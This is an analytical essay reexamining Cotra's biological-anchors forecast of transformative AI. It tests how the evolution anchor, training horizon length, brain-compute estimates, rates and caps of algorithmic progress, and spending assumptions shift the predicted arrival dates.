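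In the simplified version of the model, replacing 10⁴¹ with the lowest of these estimates makes the median arrival date about two months earlier, and using the highest makes it about three months later. A commenter on Sempere's post said the issue mattered "approximately zero", which is right about the median. The probability of arrival by 2100 changes more, from 81% with the lowest estimate to 75% with the highest.

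Even a small correction matters a lot to someone who relies on the evolution anchor alone. If the environment needs only as much computation as the brains, the requirement doubles and the anchor's median moves from 2078 to 2096. The delay is long because hardware prices reach the model's limit in 2078. After that, only economic growth raises the amount of computation that is affordable, and another tenfold increase takes 78 years.

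Sempere recognized that the evolution anchor had little weight in Cotra's forecast, but the objection mattered to him because he found the anchor persuasive as an upper bound: engineers should probably be able to produce human-level intelligence with as much computation as blind evolution used. People have used that reasoning to argue that transformative AI is likely this century even if the other anchors are wrong. With Erdil's 10⁴⁵ FLOP in place of 10⁴¹, the probability of arrival by 2100 under the evolution anchor falls from 55% to 11%.

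## Horizon length and brain comparisons

Four of the six anchors, which together carry 75% of the weight, take their compute requirement from Cotra's training formula. The formula's two most influential inputs are horizon length and the computation a machine needs to match a brain. Forecasters can't measure either directly, so they have to rely on argument and indirect evidence.

### The training formula step by step

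The formula's first input is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. The factor of ten, the brain-to-machine efficiency multiplier, allows for a machine model doing the same work less efficiently than the brain.

The next step converts the model's FLOP per second into a number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire and how quickly people read, speak and react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She used about 30, which gives the model 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

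The number of training signals is then 1,700 × P^0.8, or about 6.5×10¹⁴, roughly two per parameter. Because the exponent is below 1, a model ten times larger needs only 6.3 times as many signals. Each signal requires H seconds of experience, and each second uses 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the training run requires 6.5×10³⁰ × H FLOP.

The next table applies this to the middle of each horizon range. The other inputs match the earlier base case, with a 3-year algorithmic halving time and no cap.

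| Horizon length | Compute requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds (short) | 2×10³² | 2039 |
| 8.8 hours (medium) | 2×10³⁵ | 2050 |
| 1 year (long) | 2×10³⁸ | 2063 |

The short and long horizons are six orders of magnitude apart, which moves the date by 24 years. The shift would be 16 years if spending were still growing throughout and 26 years if it had already reached its ceiling. The exact gap between the horizons depends on the source, since Cotra's published medians for the two anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart and Epoch AI's are five.

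### What a tenfold change does

A tenfold longer horizon makes the requirement ten times larger. A tenfold increase in brain computation has a bigger effect, because it makes the model both slower to run and larger, and a larger model needs more training signals. With F for the model's FLOP per subjective second and α for the data exponent, the neural network anchors follow

training FLOP ∝ H × F^(1 + α)

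With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in brain computation raises the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in the efficiency multiplier has the same effect, because F is the product of the two. The requirement rises by only one order of magnitude in the lifetime anchor, which multiplies the brain's computation per second by a billion seconds, and in the genome anchor, which fixes the number of parameters.

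| Input multiplied by ten | Anchors | Rise in requirement (orders of magnitude) | Delay while spending grows | Delay at the spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | Neural network | 1 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |
| Brain computation, exponent 0.8 | Neural network | 1.8 | 4.9 years | 7.7 years |
| Brain computation, exponent 1 | Neural network | 2 | 5.4 years | 8.6 years |
| Brain computation | Lifetime and genome | 1 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years |

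The exponent of 1 comes from work on compute-optimal scaling, or how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. If the best model size grows as computation to the power x, the data grow as model size to the power (1 − x)/x. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) compares two measurements of x for language models. An early one by Kaplan and colleagues was about 0.73, which gives a data exponent of 0.37. A more careful one by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, using a family of models that included Chinchilla, was about 0.5, which gives a data exponent of 1.

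The constant 1,700 belongs with the exponent of 0.8, so it would be a mistake to change the exponent to 1 without also changing the constant. Changing the exponent alone would multiply the requirement by almost 800 and delay the base-case crossing by 12 years. Chinchilla used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. If each token counts as one training signal, the same ratio gives a brain-sized model 6×10¹⁵ signals, nine times as many as Cotra's formula does, and delays the crossing by about four years.

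A commenter under *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch AI, considered exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 plausible. The commenter's estimate that this range spreads the compute requirement over about 15 orders of magnitude is too high, because researchers already know roughly how much data existing models need. If the curve has to pass through a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the exponent affects only the last 3.2 orders of magnitude in model size, and the same range spreads the requirement over 4.2 orders, or 11 to 18 years. The Epoch AI researcher thought that many of the extreme measurements were noisy and that an exponent of 1 was more likely than not.

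### Why the horizon might be long

Some tasks give feedback much more slowly than others. A person balancing a pole finds out within a second whether a movement worked, while someone running a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

Cotra's main argument for long horizons was that a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would be doing jobs or research that its training data did not cover. Standard training methods are far less efficient than people. Professional video game players typically practise for a few years, but AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 needed 7,000 years of play.

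Cotra doubted that researchers could design by hand a learning method as efficient as a person's. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Researchers may have to watch two similar models learn for a long time to tell which one learns better. Evolution selected better learners over animal generations of months or years, so Cotra used the length of a generation as a naive default for the horizon.

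Meta-learning had produced little by 2020, but Cotra did not consider this strong evidence against her argument. She estimated that training a model with 3 billion parameters to master new video games in an hour would take about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That training would have cost some $200 million, and nobody had a good commercial reason to spend that much on it.

### Why it might be short

A model can learn a long task without long feedback loops. Training it to predict the next word gives a signal at every word, which is part of why Cotra puts weight on the short-horizon anchor. A model trained this way could build up concepts that it then applies to other tasks with little further training.

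People can also reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for its final result, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Or they can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a better decision, and then train the model to reach that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games roughly this way.

Even when training requires feedback over long horizons, a model may need very little of it. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

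Cotra considered several ways of averaging short and long signals. If 1% of the signals have a horizon of a year, the average horizon is at least 3.7 days, in the medium range. In another version, a fraction q of the training goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years when q is 0.2 and only 15 minutes when q is 0.8. Changing q from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the forecast date by 14 to 22 years, and evidence available in 2020 probably could not have settled which value was right.

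Cotra was at first more sympathetic to the view that long horizons would dominate, but ended up very unsure. She noticed that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to. The Epoch AI researcher leaned towards short horizons because developers had so often found ways to turn long problems into short ones. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that applying the formula to a task's full length would overestimate the computation needed, and that estimating horizon length more precisely is probably not worth the effort.

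In a 2022 review of the model, Jennifer Lin questioned an assumption that both sides share. She argued that the architectures of the time might never scale to general intelligence, whatever feedback they received, and that no one knew how to specify a set of alternatives that was small enough to search but sure to include one that worked. Cotra had considered limits of this kind but saw no strong reason to expect them, since simple training methods had already produced models with many useful abilities.

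Lin's objection is a reason to put more weight on "none of the six" anchors, which delays the median, but it does not give a different value for the horizon. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post counts somewhat against the objection, because by 2026 the scaling trends had mostly held without any new paradigm. That cannot show that the trends will hold until transformative AI.

### Experiments on horizon length

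Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of horizon length in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. They trained networks to label handwritten digits and rewarded each correct label immediately. They made the problem artificially harder by having the training method also credit each reward to earlier, irrelevant actions. The horizon h set how far back this credit reached, from 1 step to 256.

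Spreading the credit makes each estimate of how to improve the network noisier. In their analysis the variance of that estimate is approximately

A + B(h + 1/h − 2)

where A is the noise inherent in the task and B measures the noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second term disappears. For long horizons, the variance grows in proportion to h, and averaging out twice the variance takes twice as many samples. The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely: a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The fit was worse for short horizons and larger models.

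Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to horizon length, with no fixed amount added, so it exaggerates the effect of horizon length where horizons are short. If the fixed and proportional parts were equal at a horizon of 100 steps, going from 10 steps to 100 would raise training compute only 1.8-fold, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise it almost tenfold. If real tasks behave in the same way, moving from a horizon of seconds to one of minutes could raise training compute much less than the formula implies, although moving from months to years would still raise it by the full amount.

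However, the network in the experiment received a reward at every step and never had to explore. A model working on a month-long project might get only one reward, at the end, and rewards that scarce could again raise the training compute required.

Hilton and colleagues also found that a model playing Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as an equally large model labelling digits with a horizon of one step. They thought differences in horizon length could plausibly explain this, though they had not shown this directly. A factor of 2,000 changes the forecast by 9 to 14 years, so the formula's allowance for large differences between tasks is justified, even if a task's length does not predict them well.

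Hilton and colleagues measured values of x from about 0.4 to 0.8 in reinforcement learning, equivalent to data exponents from 1.5 down to 0.25. They warned against taking the exact values literally because they had not tuned a separate training run for each amount of computation. They could not rule out that careful measurement would give an x of 0.5, and so a data exponent of 1, in every domain.

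### Task length is a different quantity

Since 2025, much of the discussion of long tasks has used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The term is easy to confuse with Cotra's horizon length, and a footnote in METR's 2025 announcement cites her report as earlier work on the idea.

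Horizon length describes training, while METR's time horizon describes what the trained model can do. METR's time horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

A model can therefore have a long time horizon after training with a short horizon length. Suppose that one training signal in 10,000 comes from a task lasting a day and the rest take one second each. The average horizon length is about 10 seconds, even if the model can complete day-long tasks by the end of training. With the base case's other inputs, a horizon length of 10 seconds puts the crossing in about 2038, while mistakenly using a full day would put it in 2052.

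Alexander treats the two as the same when he argues that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But the short-horizon anchor concerns models that learn from frequent signals, and its median requirement is 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Developers could reject it only by training models with that much compute and finding that they were not transformative. Models' success on long tasks after training mostly on frequent signals makes the anchor more plausible.

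He also argues that transformative AI is unlikely to need a horizon of years, because most projects take less time or can be divided among people who each work on them for less than a year. This is a reasonable point about the tasks a model must do, but it supports a shorter training horizon only indirectly, by suggesting that fewer of the necessary skills need years of feedback.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

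Extrapolating to months or years is riskier still. METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year time horizon on self-contained tasks would not show that a model could replace a person on a three-year project.

The latest results provide some evidence about training, though they don't measure horizon length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Reinforcement learning had driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.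 It was harder to apply where success was poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cotra's case for long horizons implies some weakness of this kind, because the value of good judgment often becomes clear only later. But a philosophical argument can be short and still have no answer that a computer can check, so the difficulty there is the lack of a reliable signal, which a longer horizon would not fix.

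This evidence favours short and medium horizons for tasks with checkable answers, but leaves open which horizon applies to research judgment. Forecasters therefore have good reason to move weight away from the long-horizon anchor if they think coding and mathematics are enough for transformative AI, and less reason if they think research direction is essential.

### How much computation a brain performs

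Cotra took her brain estimate from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. The method based on the brain's mechanisms counts signals passing through synapses. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each is active roughly once every ten seconds to once a second, and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, then the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

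In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the probability that it would take more than 10²¹ below 10%. A requirement that high would add almost 11 orders of magnitude to the neural network anchors and push even the medium-horizon anchor past the evolution anchor.

In the simplified version of the full model, the median arrival year moves from 2049 to about 2059 if the brain performs ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, and to about 2042 if it performs a tenth as much. The evolution anchor doesn't change in either case, because most of the computation it counts was done by worms.

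The same calculation gives about 2038 for 10¹³ FLOP per second, the low end of the synapse-based range, and 2070 for 10¹⁷, the high end. The earlier date is somewhat too early because the calculation leaves out Cotra's reduction in the probability of compute requirements that developers could already afford. The gap between the dates also overstates how much the brain compute estimate should change her forecast. Her probability distributions already include uncertainty about the brain, so the median shifts this far only if someone moves the central estimate itself.

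The evidence for the efficiency multiplier is weaker. Cotra relied partly on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, between human technologies and their natural counterparts. Human-made devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy than the natural versions and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. Running a model seemed more like using energy than like manufacturing, so a multiplier of ten is at the optimistic end of the relevant range. A multiplier of 1,000 would delay the simplified median to about 2072.

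The lifetime anchor has its own thousandfold adjustment, because Cotra considered learning over a lifetime more like manufacturing. Hilton and colleagues provide a rough check on this factor. They estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play Dota 2 as well as an extrapolated, infinitely wide model could after 5 billion steps of the game. That makes the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient, though they expected a smaller difference for models that had already learned useful concepts elsewhere. Lowering the adjustment to a hundredfold would bring the lifetime anchor's date forward by 2.7 years but barely move the overall median.

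## Measured algorithmic progress, its rate and its cap

Scott Alexander traced most of the error in Cotra's date to her forecast of algorithmic progress. Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. Their estimates range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. In the base case, where training takes 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, training would become affordable in the early 2040s at the slowest of these rates and would already be affordable at the fastest.

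### How Cotra chose her rates

Cotra relied mainly on an experiment with image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained six open-source networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, reached that level with 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six networks, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

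Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might be too low. AlexNet's designers had tuned it for this level of accuracy, while the designers of later networks were aiming higher. The experiment's copy of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original. The figure also leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier, although in Cotra's model those savings arguably belong under hardware prices.

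Cotra also looked at algorithmic progress outside machine learning. About every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, better software halved the time needed to solve a standard set of mixed integer programming problems (optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers). Her adviser Paul Christiano thought an older survey of six fields of computing implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

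Cotra then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, for reasons that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Many researchers can work directly on improving an image classifier's score, but nobody can do that for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Progress towards it has to come from methods developed for other tasks, and may depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how large this adjustment should be.

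If algorithmic progress has no cap, shortening the halving time from the default of 3 years to 16 months moves the base-case crossing nine years earlier, from 2048.6 to 2039.6.

### Measurements from language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining old models. They collected text-prediction results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted versions of the formula

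L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, N is the effective number of parameters and D is the effective amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants. "Effective" means that N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real quantities stay the same, because newer methods make better use of the same parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

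In a comparison of about 90 versions of the formula, the compute needed for a given error was estimated to halve about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. With an 8-month halving time, the base case crosses in mid-2033. Across the interval, the crossing falls between 2030 and 2038.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the statistics can't cleanly separate the effect of budgets from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Anson Ho, who led the study, called it potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

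Sources describe the necessary correction differently. Ho wrote that yearly growth might be as much as nine times slower, which would lengthen the halving time to six years and move the base case to 2056. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a reduction of about one order of magnitude. If that reduction applies to the 22,000-fold total gain estimated for 2012 to 2023, the halving time is about one year and the base case moves to 2037.

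Prediction error is also an indirect measure of what models can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

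They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives algorithmic progress of about sixfold a year and a base-case crossing in 2029. But their k comes from only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold a year, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The full range across the three generations is from no progress to 50-fold a year. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

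The high end of that range is hard to reconcile with a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP. In the base case, any rate above about 14-fold a year since 2020 puts the crossing before December 2026. Anyone who accepts a faster rate must conclude that developers can already afford to train transformative AI, that the 2020 requirement was higher than 10³⁵ FLOP, or that the measured rate doesn't apply to that requirement.

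Ho's own best guess in early 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He guessed higher than most published estimates partly because they don't fully cover post-training, when developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to improve a model that can already predict text. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved efficiency roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

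Anthropic has since released information that also points towards fast progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and public estimates had typically been too high. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

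This affects the statistical studies because they rely on outside estimates of training compute, but it doesn't translate directly into a halving time. If the compute estimates were too high mainly for recent models, the studies attributed gains to extra computation that came from algorithms, and their estimated rates of algorithmic progress are too low. If the compute estimates were too high by the same factor at every date, the rates would not change.

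### Gains that depend on scale

Tenfold progress a year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 with a broadly similar architecture, yet at that rate its methods would be a million times more efficient. Epoch AI offers two explanations: developers now train on far better data, some of it written by other models, and some improvements save more computation the larger the training run is.

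Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of scale. They removed one modern improvement at a time from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, they reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding improvements from other research, the total reduction at small scale was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

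They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with computation, from 7.9-fold at an easy error threshold to 29-fold at a harder one. The total gain from all the changes they studied, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, was 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest 2023 runs in the comparison used around 10²³.

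Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, and transformers were already standard by then, so the rate of progress used in her model should exclude the gain from switching to them. Dividing the total gain of 3,360-fold by the 352-fold gain from the switch leaves about 9.5-fold for everything after it. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is less than 1.5-fold a year, or a halving time of 22 months, close to the 2 years that Cotra gave three of her anchors. With a 22-month halving time, the base case crosses in 2042.

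Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data were fixed. But these low figures leave out most of the gains from better data and all of those from post-training, so they probably underestimate overall progress.

If gains depend on scale, the waiting-time formula also needs a correction, because it treats the algorithmic rate as independent of hardware and spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the dependence:

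C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is larger than T, each tenfold increase in compute counts as a hundredfold increase. If compute stops growing, capability stops growing too, however good the algorithms are.

In the base case, affordable compute grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches its ceiling in 2042, and by 0.13 a year after that. Under this formula, the algorithmic halving time would then lengthen from 13 to 27 months if A is still larger than T. The paper also offers another reading, in which researchers have favoured methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find other kinds of improvement if that growth stopped.

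The share of measured algorithmic progress that comes from scale also depends on how often progress is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵. A comparison across those five orders of magnitude would count the whole increase as algorithmic progress. He argues that AI companies probably compare methods every few months and that training runs don't grow much in that time, so their internal figures should mostly reflect new ideas.

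### Does the cost of existing abilities predict the cost of new ones?

Cotra's model requires an estimate of how fast the compute needed for transformative AI falls, but researchers can measure such declines only for abilities that some model already has. If old and new methods follow parallel lines when capability is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the new methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, and today's measurements apply to transformative AI as well.

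If the newer method's line is steeper, the saving grows with the level of ability, so measurements on existing models understate the saving for more capable ones. Epoch AI reports that in the transformer experiments, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶. Extending that trend to 10³⁵ FLOP gives a saving of more than a billionfold. That figure should not be taken literally, but it shows how much a difference in slope can matter over such a long extrapolation.

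Other fields provide some support for larger gains on harder problems. Ho and colleagues cite Koch and colleagues, who found that mixed integer programming software from 2020 was 50 times faster than software from around 2001. But 62% of a recent set of problems went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds, which is over 800 times faster. Alexander similarly argues that by 2019, AlexNet's level of accuracy was so easy to reach that few large savings remained.

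The computation needed to match existing abilities falls unusually fast, partly because developers can train a new model on an existing model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training computation, not counting BERT's own training. Distillation can't provide an ability that no model has yet. Developers can also choose training data to suit benchmarks they know in advance.

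The fastest estimates come from this kind of catching up. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher grouped models by capability and tracked how the least computation used to reach each level fell over time. It fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the trends, halving every 2 months, and 16-fold a year at the median. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

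A few unusual models could easily distort trends like these, and commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* discussed whether this had happened. Three capability levels without the suspect models still showed gains of 16-fold to 26-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study, withdrew one criticism after seeing reruns that left out one model at a time. The fast trend therefore seems real, but it describes developers catching up to existing capabilities more than those who will first train a transformative system.

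Prices for using models have also fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they found a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this threefold rate with the 8-month halving time from the 2024 language model study and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three imply halving times between 6 and 8 months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the first is based on the price of running models, the second on their prediction error during training, and the third on informal judgment.

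A comparison at fixed compute is closer to the input Cotra's model requires, because it shows how much more a developer can achieve with the same budget. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* made such comparisons within Alibaba's Qwen family and found gains equivalent to between 1 and 10 times more compute a year, with higher figures over longer periods. Distillation may still have contributed to these gains, since other companies already had more capable models.

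The next table enters the main estimates into the base case, starting in 2020 and with no cap.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Crossing date | Dates across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 3-year halving time | 1.3-fold | 2048.6 | – |
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 2040.5 | – |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 2039.6 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, prediction error | 2.8-fold | 2033.5 | 2030 to 2038 |
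| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | 6-fold | 2029.3 | by 2025 to 2070 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2027.7 | by 2025 to 2037 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20-fold | 2026.2 | by 2025 to 2037 |

The evidence is good enough to reject the 3-year default for existing language model abilities. For transformative AI, rates from about 1.5-fold to sixfold a year seem defensible. Choosing a rate near the bottom of that range means assuming that most recent gains came from distillation, better data for known tasks and growing scale, and that little of this carries over to transformative AI.

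### Why the rate and the cap have to change together

All the dates in that table assume that algorithms can keep improving for as long as necessary. Suppose instead that they can reduce the requirement by at most L orders of magnitude. After t years the requirement is

R − min(at, L)

with R and *a* as in the waiting-time formula. If algorithms reach the cap before the crossing, *a* drops out of the calculation, and the date depends only on L, hardware and spending.

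If algorithmic progress can cut the requirement by at most 100-fold, the base case crosses in 2055 whether the requirement falls at the default rate, halves every year, or falls sixfold a year. The two faster rates reach the cap in 2027 and 2023, respectively, instead of 2040, but the developer then has to wait for cheaper hardware and economic growth to close the rest of the gap.

| Cap on total saving | 3-year halving | 1-year halving | 8-month halving | Sixfold a year | Halving time below which the rate stops mattering |
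|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2055.1 | 2055.1 | 2055.1 | 2055.1 | 5.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2048.6 | 2047.6 | 2047.6 | 2047.6 | 2.8 years |
| 10,000-fold | 2048.6 | 2041.2 | 2041.2 | 2041.2 | 1.6 years |
| 100,000-fold | 2048.6 | 2037.5 | 2037.5 | 2037.5 | 13 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2048.6 | 2037.1 | 2033.9 | 2033.9 | 8 months |
| None | 2048.6 | 2037.1 | 2033.5 | 2029.3 | – |

Varying the rate and the cap one at a time would miss the 2029 date in the bottom row, because a faster rate doesn't change the date under a 100-fold cap, and raising the cap above 1,000-fold doesn't change it at the default rate. When the cap is the limiting factor, raising it tenfold brings the crossing forward by 7.5 years if spending has reached its ceiling and by 3.7 years if spending is still growing.

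The simplified version of the full model, which has all six anchors and a median of 2049, behaves in the same way. Giving every anchor a one-year halving time but keeping Cotra's caps moves the median only to 2047, and faster rates move it no further. Removing the caps but keeping her rates also brings it forward by less than two years. Making both changes moves the median to about 2040, and a sixfold yearly saving with no caps moves it to 2033.

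These calculations stop progress abruptly at the cap, whereas Cotra's model slows it down gradually. She has the medium-horizon requirement falling by three orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2100, although steady halving every 2 years would achieve that in 20 years. A simple curve with this behaviour, though not necessarily the one she used, is

reduction after t years = L × (1 − e^(−at/L))

Under a gradual cap, progress starts at the full rate and slows as it approaches L. With a 1,000-fold cap, the base case crosses in 2054.7 at the default rate, in 2048.8 with a one-year halving time and in 2047.6 with a sixfold yearly saving. Shortening the halving time from three years to one therefore brings the crossing forward by about six years, compared with only one year under the hard cap. A gradual cap delays the crossing more when progress is slow, because the curve begins to flatten long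 before it reaches the limit. With a 100-fold cap, the three dates are 2057.4, 2055.2 and 2055.1, so the rate has little effect under either version.

On the medium-horizon path from the first section, the gradual curve moves the crossing from 2044 to 2050. Doubling the rate then brings the crossing forward by almost four years instead of a few months. A curve that stayed steep for longer would give results between these two versions.

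None of the studies measures a cap, but some suggest that Cotra's values are low. Image classifiers became 44 times more efficient in seven years, which on a log scale is most of the 100-fold improvement she allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors for the whole century. Halving every 13 months for 21 years, as in her evidence on mixed integer programming, compounds to almost 700,000-fold, more than her largest cap. Koch and colleagues found only a 50-fold speed-up in the same field, which is below every cap she chose.

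Comparison with the human brain suggests a much higher cap. Cotra estimates that a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32, eleven orders of magnitude less than the base-case requirement. People owe some of their abilities to evolution, so machines that learn from scratch may always need more computation than that. Still, the comparison gives no particular reason to expect progress to stop after two or three orders of magnitude.

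A high measured rate is evidence against a low cap, if the rate applies to transformative AI. At sixfold a year since 2020, algorithms would have reduced the compute requirement about 250,000-fold by December 2026, more than any cap in Cotra's model allows. At 1.6-fold a year, the reduction would be only about 26-fold, and all her caps would still be possible. A forecaster who enters the sixfold rate but keeps Cotra's caps is therefore assuming that algorithmic progress towards transformative AI has already ended.

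## Spending ceilings and hardware prices

Bigger budgets and cheaper hardware close about 70% of the gap in the base case. Economic data are now available for the first years of Cotra's forecasts of both.

### How Cotra set the spending path

Cotra's spending forecast starts at $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, which required spending to double about every six months from 2020. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote her view that excitement about deep learning would raise budgets to a few hundred million dollars before companies had to show much revenue.

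She set the growth in spending after 2025 by working backwards from 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large. If one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, it could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to build transformative AI. She expected the whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending must double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

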